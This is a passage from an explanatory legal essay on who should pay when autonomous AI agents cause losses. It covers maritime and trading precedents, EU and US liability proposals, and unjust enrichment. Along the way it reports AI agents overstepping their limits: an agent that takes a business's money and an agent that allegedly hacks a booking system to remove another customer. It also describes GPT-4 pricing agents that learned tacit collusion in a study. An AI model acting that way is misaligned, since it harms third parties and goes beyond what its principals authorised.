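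Two later cases involved technology companies. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit allowed a trafficking victim to sue Salesforce, which had sold software to Backpage, a website notorious for advertising sex. Salesforce had allegedly given Backpage personalised support and helped it grow when Backpage's role in trafficking was public knowledge. In 2024 the District of Columbia Circuit rejected claims against Apple, Tesla and other companies over children injured or killed while mining cobalt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They had bought cobalt through a global supply chain, and the court did not think these ordinary purchases made the companies participants in a venture with the people running the mines.

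These cases suggest how V's three beneficiaries could lose their protection if a similar statute applied to AI agents. C is the most exposed. Selling computing power to anyone who pays is like selling cobalt on the open market, but if V's bank had told C about the theft and C had then helped the agent move to faster machines, C would look more like Salesforce.

A is like the hotel brands, except that A knew nothing. If A learns where the money comes from and keeps collecting it, A is no longer innocent but may still not be participating in anything. Paying the agent's next server bill to keep the money coming would be participation, and A could then owe later victims for all their losses.

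B could read about the theft in the newspaper, realise why the shop is suddenly so busy, and go on serving V's customers. B would then know about the harm and profit from it, but still would not have taken part in what the agent did.

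## How has the law treated gains from accidents and automated decisions?

If nobody did wrong when the agent took V's money, cases about storms, floods and malfunctioning trading software are closer precedents than cases of theft or fraud, because they too can involve one innocent person gaining and another losing. Courts and legislators have sometimes made the person who gained pay, but they have rarely treated the gain alone as enough reason.

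### Sharing a loss at sea

When a crew throws some of the cargo overboard to save a ship in a storm, the rule of general average makes everyone whose property is saved share the loss. The Roman *Digest* credits the rule to the sea law of Rhodes, and shipping contracts today usually adopt a version called the York-Antwerp Rules.

Suppose a ship worth $6 million is carrying Ana's cargo, worth $3 million, and Ben's, worth $1 million. The crew throws Ben's cargo overboard, and everything else arrives safely. The loss is 10% of the $10 million at risk, so each owner bears 10% (the figures are invented):

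| | Value at risk | Share of the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | $6 million | $600,000 | Pays $600,000 |
| Ana | $3 million | $300,000 | Pays $300,000 |
| Ben | $1 million | $100,000 | Receives $900,000 |

Ben bears a share too, since otherwise he would be the only owner to lose nothing.

Ana owes Ben $300,000 only because his loss saved her goods, even if she was a thousand miles away and unaware of it at the time. This rule is close to the beneficiary-pays principle. The rule also limits what Ana owes to the value of what she still has. If the ship sinks the next day with everything on board, she owes nothing for Ben's cargo.

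But the rule requires someone to have made the sacrifice deliberately, for the safety of the whole voyage. If a wave sweeps Ben's cargo off the deck, he bears the loss alone, even if the ship survives only because the loss made it lighter. One practical reason for the difference is that a master with minutes to act should throw out whatever is easiest to reach, without worrying about whose it is. Owners would probably accept the rule before sailing, because none of them knows whose cargo will be thrown out.

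V never joined a venture with A, and the agent did not take V's money to save anything they both had at stake. General average would suit a different case better. Suppose an AI agent manages several clients' investments in a common account. During a market crash, it sells one client's holdings at a terrible price to stop the lender from seizing the whole account. The other clients would have good reason to share that loss, even if no person had approved the sale.

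### The ship that damaged a dock

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered a loss to someone outside the voyage. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm began. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out, while the wind and waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 in damage.

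The court found that the master had acted prudently, since casting off would have been reckless. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The judges imagined a crew taking a valuable cable lying on the dock to moor its ship more securely. The dock's owner could recover the value of the cable, however urgent the crew's need.

Gain alone would not have made the shipowner liable. The Supreme Court of Minnesota said the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown her against the dock. The dock might then have stopped the ship from drifting onto rocks, so the shipowner could have gained just as much and the dock could have suffered the same damage. But nobody would have chosen to save the ship at the dock's expense.

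Two judges dissented. Justice Lewis thought that someone who builds a dock and does business with ships accepts the risk of storms. Lewis also pointed out that, on the majority's reasoning, the shipowner would not have owed the $500 if the crew had used stronger ropes from the start, which does seem odd.

Sussmann's *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation* explains the majority's position as an "incomplete privilege". In an emergency you may use someone else's property to save your own, and the owner may not stop you, but you must pay for any damage. In a Vermont case from 1908, a dock owner's employee untied a boat that was sheltering from a storm. The boat was wrecked, and the court held the dock owner liable.

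Other courts have been less willing to make the shipowner pay. Sussmann describes a 1967 Canadian case in which a storm pressed a ship against a wharf in Newfoundland, causing $6,500 of damage, and the wharf's owner lost. The court distinguished *Vincent* because nobody had alleged that the crew damaged the wharf to save the ship, but added that it was inclined to agree with the dissenting judges in that case.

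An American rule that Sussmann quotes distinguishes more clearly between the person who chooses to act and the person who benefits. If a passer-by breaks your fence to drag a stranger's dinghy out of a flood, the passer-by is liable for the fence, although only the stranger gained. The rule does not require the stranger, who is in the same position as A, to pay.

The rule would be harder to apply if an AI agent had been looking after the *Reynolds* and had tightened the ropes by itself. A court would have to decide whether to treat the agent like the crew or like the wind. Treating it like the crew would probably be fairer, because the shipowner would have put it in charge of saving the ship.

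### The flood and the cattle

The owner of the *Reynolds* had to pay because people chose to hold the ship at the dock. Article 23 of the *Civil Code of the Philippines* (1949) does not require any such choice. It makes a defendant "liable for indemnity if through the act or event he was benefited", even when the damage to another's property was not due to his fault or negligence.

Tolentino (1977), in *An Examination of the Civil Code on Human Relations*, repeats the example given by the Code's drafters. A flood drives a farmer's cattle onto a neighbour's higher land without the farmer's knowledge. The cattle survive, but the neighbour loses a crop. The drafters accepted that the farmer was not at fault but thought the farmer should still compensate the neighbour. A shipowner whose ship was thrown against the dock by the storm would be in much the same position, but would have owed nothing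 in Minnesota.

According to Tolentino, the farmer owes no more than the gain, and the neighbour has to prove its size. Suppose the flood would have drowned $5,000 worth of cattle. The farmer owes $5,000 if the crop was worth $8,000, but only $2,000 if the crop was worth $2,000. A different baseline could change both amounts. If the cattle could easily have reached another hill, the neighbour's field may not have benefited the farmer at all.

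V would not need Article 23 against A. Article 22 requires people to return what they acquire at another's expense without a legal ground, which fits A's $60,000 better. Article 23 is more relevant to a claim against B. If taking money counts as damage, the agent's act damaged V's property, and B gained $25,000 because of that act. Read literally, the article could make B pay up to $25,000 towards the money V lost. It would not cover V's $30,000 of lost trade, because Tolentino excludes the victim's unrealised profits.

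This would go much further than the English law of unjust enrichment, and a court might well refuse to go that far. In the drafters' example, the farmer's own animals were on the neighbour's land. Tolentino also explains the rule using someone enriched by their own involuntary act, whereas B did nothing to V. The drafters probably did not intend the rule to cover a rival's extra business, although the word "event" makes that reading hard to rule out.

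There is little sign that courts have tested these limits. Tolentino's lecture cites no decision applying Article 23. *Persons 16* (lexinmotion, 2020), a post on a blog for law students, calls the provisions after Article 21 mere "reading matters" because the Supreme Court has not discussed them much and they do not come up in the bar exam. A student blog is weak evidence about case law, but Article 23 is still better evidence of what legislators were willing to enact than of what happens when someone tries to collect.

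### Trades at 250 times the market price

Software, unlike a flood, can make contracts. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered such contracts in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), where two companies' programs had made a series of extraordinary trades overnight with nobody watching.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that was the main source of the orders that kept the market supplied. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for Bitcoin and Ether. By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought Ether on their behalf at the best price available.

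That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on other people's orders. The program's designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether in case there were too few orders to work from. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,090 Bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04, it would have received about 12. The software had spent some 3,000 Bitcoin on behalf of one customer whose account held only about 13.5. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

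Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. If a seller leaves a zero off a price and you notice, you usually can't hold the seller to that price. But nobody at B2C2 could have noticed a mistake when the trades were made, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The judges decided by four to one that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. B2C2's program was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what Boonen had designed it to do. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. They would also have considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

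The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal accepted that Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in an unusual market. He hoped to be well placed if something unlikely happened, but he did not know about Quoine's error and was not trying to trap anyone. The court also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

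Quoine's unjust enrichment argument failed because the contracts were valid. The court agreed that B2C2 would gain a great deal, but the contracts entitled it to that gain. Under Quoine's terms, completed trades were irreversible. A notice on Quoine's website warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but Quoine had not drawn users' attention to the notice well enough to make it part of the agreement.

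B2C2 was therefore entitled to the proceeds, but it did not get the Bitcoin back. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to return the coins because their price had risen so much that returning them would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. The amount of damages was left for a later hearing.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the majority had looked at the wrong moment. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. That was easy to answer, because B2C2 emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought it was unconscionable to keep a windfall after recognising it as the result of a major error, at least when returning it would not harm the recipient or any innocent third party.

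Quoine had been careless, which makes it less sympathetic than V. Mance replied that a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same thing, and a court would still need an answer. This is similar to Goodin and Barry's view that someone can receive a gain innocently and then do wrong by keeping it.

The majority's best argument was that both sides had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to check the results. That is a good reason to hold traders to their bargains, but it doesn't help A much, because V never made a bargain.

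The majority's test would also be hard to apply to modern AI agents. Boonen's program did exactly what he had written, but an agent built on a language model is less predictable, so a court might learn very little from its makers' intentions. If two such agents agreed on an absurd price and no human knew, the majority's test would usually let the side that gained keep the money. Mance's test would be easier to use because it does not depend on what the agent's makers were thinking when they built it.

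### When exchanges cancel trades

Stock exchanges can avoid these questions about knowledge because their rules let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades made at prices far enough from the market.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. A few shares traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, later reported that exchanges had cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the price at about 2:40.

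Suppose a share was worth $40 at 2:40. A buyer who paid $15 a few minutes later lost the whole $25 gain because the price had fallen by 62.5%, while one who paid $17 kept a $23 gain because the fall was only 57.5%. Neither buyer had done anything wrong, and nobody asked what either of them knew.

A fixed threshold can even make an innocent person worse off than if they had never traded. Suppose the first buyer had resold the share for $30 before the exchange cancelled the purchase. The resale would stand, so the buyer would have to buy another share to deliver. If the price had returned to $40, the buyer would lose $10. A court applying the change of position defence would take the resale into account, but an exchange that has to sort out 20,000 trades in an evening can't easily do so.

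Exchanges then adopted clearer thresholds for cancelling trades, including a 30% price move for events affecting many stocks at once. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital mistakenly left one of its eight servers without new software. The SEC found that on 1 August, while processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the traders on the other side of the remaining deals kept their gains.

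Like Quoine, Knight caused the loss through its own carelessness. It was also a professional firm that knew the cancellation rules before it started trading. Quoine might have won if it had made its own rule equally clear, since 250 times the market price would exceed any sensible threshold for cancelling trades.

A payment network for AI agents could adopt a similar rule, such as holding each large payment for a day and returning the money if the owner reported that nobody had authorised it. V might then have recovered the full $100,000 without having to show what A or C knew. But honest sellers like C would have to wait a day before they could rely on a large payment. The rule would also have to be in place beforehand, and it would do nothing about B.

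### High prices without an agreement

Pricing agents can harm thousands of customers at once without any transaction looking like an error. Suppose two shops use AI agents to set their prices. Whenever one agent cuts its price, the other soon does the same, and both shops earn less. If both agents learn from this to stop undercutting each other, prices stay high, even though the owners have never spoken.

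Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had two agents based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, set prices for competing products in a simulated market over 300 rounds. In each round, the agents saw earlier prices and their own sales and profits before choosing a price. They could leave notes for themselves but could not communicate with each other. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

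The researchers compared two sets of instructions. In one, they told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, and were higher with the first. The agents often wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war. So a shop owner could raise prices for everyone with an instruction that sounds innocent. However, the experiment had only two sellers and simulated customers, and it is harder to keep prices high with many sellers.

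A shop can gain less from a higher price than its customers lose. Suppose an item costs each shop $8, and a shop can sell 1,000 of them at $10 or 800 at $12. Raising the price increases the shop's profit from $2,000 to $3,200, a gain of $1,200. The 800 remaining customers pay $1,600 more in total, and the other 200 go without. Even if the shop gave up its whole gain, it could not fully compensate its customers.

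If each shop's agent learned by itself to keep prices high, customers would probably have no claim, because high prices alone would not break the main American law against price-fixing or its European equivalent. The American law, section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies only if there is an agreement. The European rule also covers looser coordination between companies, but it does not stop a company from independently watching its rivals and adapting to what they do.

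Recent changes in American law mostly concern competitors that use the same pricing software. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same program, because buying the same software did not by itself restrain competition. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. It is unclear whether two shops that use the same general-purpose language model have a "common" algorithm. Even if they do, a customer would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. Heine and Quintavalla's proposal, which is not law, would remove this requirement by charging owners who gain when their systems learn to fix prices.

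A seller outside the arrangement may profit too. When several companies secretly agreed to raise the price of lifts, other manufacturers found that they could also charge more. An Austrian railway company bought from one of these outsiders at an inflated price. In *Kone* (2014), the European Court of Justice ruled that national law could not automatically prevent such a customer from claiming compensation from the cartel's members. The claim was against those members, not the outsider that had received the money. If AI agents had raised the price without any agreement, there would have been no cartel to sue, and the outsider would still have kept the extra money.

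## Do AI liability laws and proposals treat benefit as a reason to pay?

A user in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user may never have imagined it would do this, but he used it because he wanted a place in the class.

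Suppose the agent had also cancelled a second booking by mistake, and that place had gone to a woman at the top of the waiting list. She gained as much from the hack as the agent's user did, but she is a mere beneficiary, while he chose to use the agent and hoped to gain from it. A few proposals for AI liability would treat that hope as a reason to make him pay, but none of them would make her pay.

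### Benefit combined with earlier control

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes a rule for cases in which nobody seems to be responsible for a bad outcome. Responsibility should go first to people who meet two conditions:

1. They intentionally and voluntarily exercised some earlier control, and this caused the present situation to be out of control.
2. They expected to benefit personally when they did so.

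The Australian user meets both conditions. He could have booked a different class himself, and he gave the task to an agent because he wanted a place in this one. The woman on the waiting list also wanted a place, but she did nothing to expose the booking system to an AI agent.

The rule depends on what people expected when they gave up control, so their later profits don't matter. A founder who launches a trading agent to make money is responsible for what it does even if it never earns any, while someone who receives a windfall from the agent is not. The rule excludes all three of V's beneficiaries. A expected money from the agent but never controlled it. B had no control and expected nothing. C expected payment, but the agent was already running by itself when C sold it computing power. C would be more likely to be liable if it had designed its service so that nobody could switch the agent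 off.

Gong claims that, in theory, at least one person meets both conditions in every responsibility gap. This is plausible for most commercial agents, because companies usually launch them to make money, as the founders of the company that ran V's agent presumably did.

But exceptions are easy to imagine. Suppose a retired programmer releases a free agent that helps food banks find cheap supplies. She tests it carefully, takes no money and doesn't put her name on it. The agent then empties a wholesaler's account. She exercised the earlier control but expected no benefit for herself.

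The programmer is a counterexample if "personal benefits" means only something like money or convenience. The term could also include the satisfaction she may have expected from helping people, but then the second condition would exclude hardly anybody, because almost everyone who does something voluntarily expects some satisfaction from it.

Control and expected benefit can also belong to different people. An engineer on a fixed salary might launch an agent because her manager told her to, while shareholders who have never heard of it expect the profits. Treating the company as a single person would solve this case, but not one where a hobbyist publishes an agent for free and strangers collect what it earns.

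It is also unclear why expected benefit should matter so much. Suppose two people release identical agents with identical precautions, one for money and the other out of curiosity, and each agent takes $100,000 from a stranger. The victims' losses are the same, so it would be odd to tell the second victim that nobody is responsible because the person who released the agent didn't expect to profit.

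The best defence of the condition is that people who expose others to a risk for their own gain have less reason to complain when they must pay for the resulting harm. That could justify making the profit-seeker pay before the hobbyist when both contributed to the same harm. The rule allows this because it only determines who should be *primarily* responsible. The condition is less persuasive as a test of whether anyone is responsible at all.

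Even when the rule identifies someone, V may not get any money. The founders might be responsible for what their agent did but have no money left to pay V. A would still have V's $40,000, and the rule would not require A to return it.

### The European idea of an operator

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommended strict liability for operators of technologies that can cause significant harm in public places, such as self-driving cars. It defined the operator as the person who both controls the risk connected with the technology's operation and benefits from that operation.

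German traffic law helps to explain why benefit might belong in this definition. If a courier knocks down a pedestrian while driving a company's van, strict liability falls on the van's keeper, roughly the person who decides how to use it and runs it on their own account. The courier controls the van, but does so for the company. Asking who benefits leads the pedestrian to the company, which probably has more money and better insurance.

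An AI system can have two operators. The owner of a self-driving car is the "frontend operator", because the owner decides where it goes and benefits from the ride. The firm that keeps updating the software and provides essential support is the "backend operator". The expert group would have held the operator with more control over the risk strictly liable. For a highly autonomous car, this would often be the firm. Benefit is therefore part of the test for who counts as an operator, but which operator pays does not depend on who benefits more.

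In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on AI liability and attached a draft. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable, while operators of other systems could have escaped liability by proving that they were not at fault. The draft defined a frontend operator as someone who had some control over the risk and benefited from the system's operation. Its definition of a backend operator required control but not benefit.

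Under the draft, benefit did not affect how much anyone owed. Strict liability was capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain financial losses, whatever the operator had earned. If several operators were liable, they would have split the cost in proportion to the control each had. For example, if two operators owed a victim €100,000 and one had 90% of the profits but 20% of the control, that operator's share would have been €20,000.

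The draft would also have made the operator pay when a stranger tampered with an AI system and caused harm, if the victim could not trace the stranger or the stranger could not pay. When the wrongdoer is missing, Butt and other defenders of the beneficiary-pays principle look for someone who gained, whereas the Parliament looked for someone who had been in a position to control the risk.

A would not have been an operator under either text, because a passive claim to the agent's earnings gives A no influence over the agent. A might have become one by helping to choose the agent's instructions. The woman on the waiting list would not have been an operator either, however much she benefited from the class.

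### What European law requires

The Parliament's draft never became law. In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept each member state's fault rules but made claims under them easier to prove. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases it could have presumed that the company's fault caused the system to do what it did. The victim could have sued whoever was at fault, including a developer or a user, and benefit would have been irrelevant. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

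The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024. Member states must write it into their own laws by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

The new directive treats software as a product, so the developer of an AI system can be liable as its manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove fault, only that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people were entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. A court can presume part of this if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. In most cases a developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

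This would be little use to V, whose business lost money and customers. The directive lets individuals claim for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or property used only for work. If a defective AI system burned down a building, a family living there could claim for their furniture, but a baker with a shop there could not claim for the ovens. V would have to rely on national law.

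If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can pursue the importer, and perhaps a warehouse company or a shop further down the chain. These businesses normally make money from the product, but their liability doesn't depend on it. A shop that sold the product at a loss would be just as liable as one that doubled its money, and neither could limit its liability to what it had earned.

The directive takes commercial purpose into account in one respect, by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The retired programmer's food bank agent would probably qualify, but a company that gave away the same agent in exchange for users' personal data generally would not. This resembles Gong's second condition, since liability falls on the person who hopes to gain rather than the volunteer. The exemption protects people who share their work for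 nothing, but a victim's rights can then depend on why the developer wrote the software.

### Three American bills

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on existing liability law. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". However, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents for deciding who should pay, especially since both the developer and the user influence what an agent does.

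Members of Congress have put forward several bills that would answer this question more directly:

| | Who would pay | Is fault necessary? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | For some claims | In a Senate committee, with no recorded vote |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Yes | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
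| CLAIM Act | Developers | No | A discussion draft, released on 7 October 2026 |

In their published outlines, none of the three makes anyone liable for having benefited.

Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) in September 2025 with Josh Hawley as a cosponsor, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would apply product liability law to AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products as grounds for a claim. Private victims and the federal and state attorneys general could sue.

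Some of these claims would require a developer to have been careless. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which argues that the bill would hold back American AI, quotes the bill's phrase "failure to exercise reasonable care". Other claims would not require carelessness, although PolicyRisk's *S2937* notes that the bill limits this strict liability when a deployer has made a major unauthorised change to the product.

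According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill may also let a victim sue the deployer if the developer is insolvent or out of reach, and the deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer. As in Europe, the substitute defendant is a company that helped put the product to use. But V's deployer has dissolved, so V would have to hope that another firm had built the underlying model and that the model was defective.

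The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* gives victims four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. That would at least give V time to find out which company's model was behind an agent's payment, which could take months.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked websites and other companies. Hawley wants to treat an agent as a product. If an agent shuts down a bank, he says, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

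The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) writes in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. An operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

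Under these terms, the Australian user would probably owe nothing unless he knew what his agent was likely to do. The developer would be more likely to be liable. Many agents can now hack, so a developer could rarely claim ignorance, and most disputes would probably be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

Reports differ on whether the bill has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it. A day later, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described only plans to introduce it, and Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". Both this bill and the AI LEAD Act will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

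Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, goes furthest of the three. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The proposal is also the least advanced, since Trahan released it for discussion and could change its terms before she introduces it.

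### Harms that could still leave nobody liable

Gabriel Weil warned that nobody might be liable for what an AI agent did. The AI Agent Accountability Act would reduce that risk but not remove it. If the operator had no idea that the agent would hack anyone, and the developer had built in every reasonable safeguard, neither would be liable.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. But V would still have to show that the defendant did something that makes them liable, such as acting carelessly. The rule also does not cover people like A, who did not develop, modify or use the agent.

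Vicarious liability does not fill the gap either, because it requires someone else to have committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent with no legal duties cannot commit one. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* presents giving agents their own duties as a way to solve this problem. V could then point to a wrong by the agent, but would still need an owner who could pay.

Strict liability would be a simpler solution, but many proposals for it are limited to much worse harms than V's. LaCasse reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended to senators that both developers and deployers be strictly liable for serious physical injuries and deaths connected to AI cyberattacks. For other losses, Ohm suggested letting victims sue under the hacking statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model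 bill for legislators, applies only when the most powerful AI systems cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

These limits make sense if strict liability is a response to danger. American courts already impose it on people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite, even if they were careful. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that developing the most advanced AI is also abnormally dangerous. On this argument, a developer pays for having created an unusual risk, and would owe just as much if the project had lost money.

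Benefit has even counted against strict liability. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, courts deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous consider, among other factors, whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. A court could therefore treat AI's wide benefits as a reason not to make its developers strictly liable. Victims could fairly object that if everyone gains from a dangerous activity, the few people it injures should not bear the cost, though the approach may be sensible for a power station that serves a whole town.

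Of these proposals, the CLAIM Act would probably help V most, assuming that its final version covers financial losses. It would not help if the dissolved company had also developed the agent. Carolina Rossini judged on 2 December 2026 that important gaps in liability remained, especially for the developers of AI models (Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*).

### Taking the profits made by algorithms

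The law of unjust enrichment does treat benefit as a reason to pay. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan, in *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm* (2024), propose using it against social media platforms that profit from harmful algorithms. A platform earns more from advertising when people spend longer on it, and the posts that hold their attention may also harm them.

Suppose an algorithm that promotes extreme diets raises a platform's yearly profit from $100 million to $110 million. It also does $50 of harm to each of 500,000 teenagers, or $25 million in total (the figures are invented). Few teenagers would hire a lawyer over $50, and each would struggle to prove that the videos had caused their problems. A claim for the platform's gain would avoid both difficulties. If the platform had to give up the extra $10 million, it would also have no financial reason to keep the algorithm.

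The most obvious difficulty is measuring the gain, because the $10 million figure depends on what the platform would have earned with a safer algorithm. The platform might argue that a different algorithm would have earned just as much, while its critics might compare its profits with those of a site that recommends nothing. Even if everyone agreed on $10 million, it would cover less than half of the harm.

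It is also hard to show that the platform gained at the teenagers' expense. Its money came from advertisers, who got the advertising they paid for. The teenagers lost time and health, which the platform never received. An English court that required a direct transfer of value would probably reject the claim.

American law is more flexible, because it can make a wrongdoer give up the profits of a wrong even if they exceed the victim's loss. But it generally reserves this remedy for conscious wrongdoers. A platform might qualify if its own research had shown that its algorithm was harming teenagers. The claim would depend on what the platform knew and did, as well as on what it earned. A shop that sold more diet books because of the videos would also have gained from the harm, but it would owe nothing.

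Companies that build AI have already faced unjust enrichment claims over their training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, several writers argued that OpenAI had unjustly profited by training its models on their books. In February 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed that claim because the writers had not alleged that OpenAI obtained the benefit through fraud, mistake, coercion or a request. The judge allowed them to try again, and their main copyright claim continued separately. OpenAI's gain alone was therefore not enough to support an unjust enrichment claim, even though the company had chosen to use the writers' work.

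Regulators have sometimes taken away a gain without requiring payment. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition software it had developed with users' photographs, but the users received no money. Because the company was accused of deception, the case is very different from charging someone for an innocent gain.

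V could have an unjust enrichment claim against the developer of the agent that took V's money, if the developer received a share of it. If the developer charged a 5% commission on everything its agents brought in, it would have received $5,000 of V's $100,000, and V could argue for its return, as with the money A received. If the developer instead charged a flat $200 a month, it would have earned the same amount whether or not the agent robbed anyone, and V would struggle to identify any gain from the taking.

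## How much would beneficiaries owe, and would it reduce harm?

A 5% commission on V's money is easy to measure, because the developer would have received none of it if the agent had left V alone. Most gains are harder to measure. Measuring a gain means comparing the beneficiary's position with a baseline, and philosophers disagree about which baseline to use.

### Better off than what?

Simon Caney holds that a person benefits from something if they are better off with it than they would be without it. Caney's example is a group of parents who take turns driving one another's children to school. Each parent benefits because they would otherwise have to drive every day.

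This baseline gives strange results when the likely alternative was also bad. Suppose an employer pays a worker $2 an hour for a job that should pay $10, and the worker would otherwise be unemployed. On Caney's baseline, the worker has benefited from being exploited. Butt instead compares the actual world with one in which the people involved dealt with each other justly and by consent, even if that was never likely. On Butt's baseline, the worker has lost $8 an hour.

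*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* tests both baselines on an example from Norbert Anwander. Some white businesses in South Africa, accused of profiting from apartheid, argued that they would have done better overall without it. Suppose one made $10 million under apartheid but would have made $12 million under a just government (the figures are invented). It is $2 million worse off on Butt's baseline, and also on Caney's if a just government was the likely alternative. So it would owe nothing, but Barry and Kirby think it should owe something for profiting from an unjust regime.

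They therefore suggest that a process can also benefit someone by putting them in a good state, whether or not they would have been better off without it. On this view, the company benefited from apartheid because apartheid produced its profits. The view also answers an objection Caney raises about climate change. He argues that the Industrial Revolution cannot have made people alive today better off than they would otherwise have been, because without it they would never have been born. On this view they still benefited, because it gave them cheap energy and many other good things.

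This third account is better at identifying beneficiaries than at showing how much they owe. The South African company might owe all $10 million, or only what it saved by underpaying black workers. Barry and Kirby offer no formula, and they think more than one account of benefit could be correct.

A could be in the same position as the South African company. Suppose A's claim to the agent's earnings was worth $80,000 until news of the theft made it worthless. A received $60,000 but lost $80,000, so A would have been $20,000 better off if the agent had left V alone. On Caney's baseline, A has not benefited. But it would be odd if A could keep V's money because A's investment had done badly. When we can trace a sum from the victim to the recipient, it seems better to start with that sum. We can't do that for B, because B's gain depends entirely on what B would have sold if V had stayed open.

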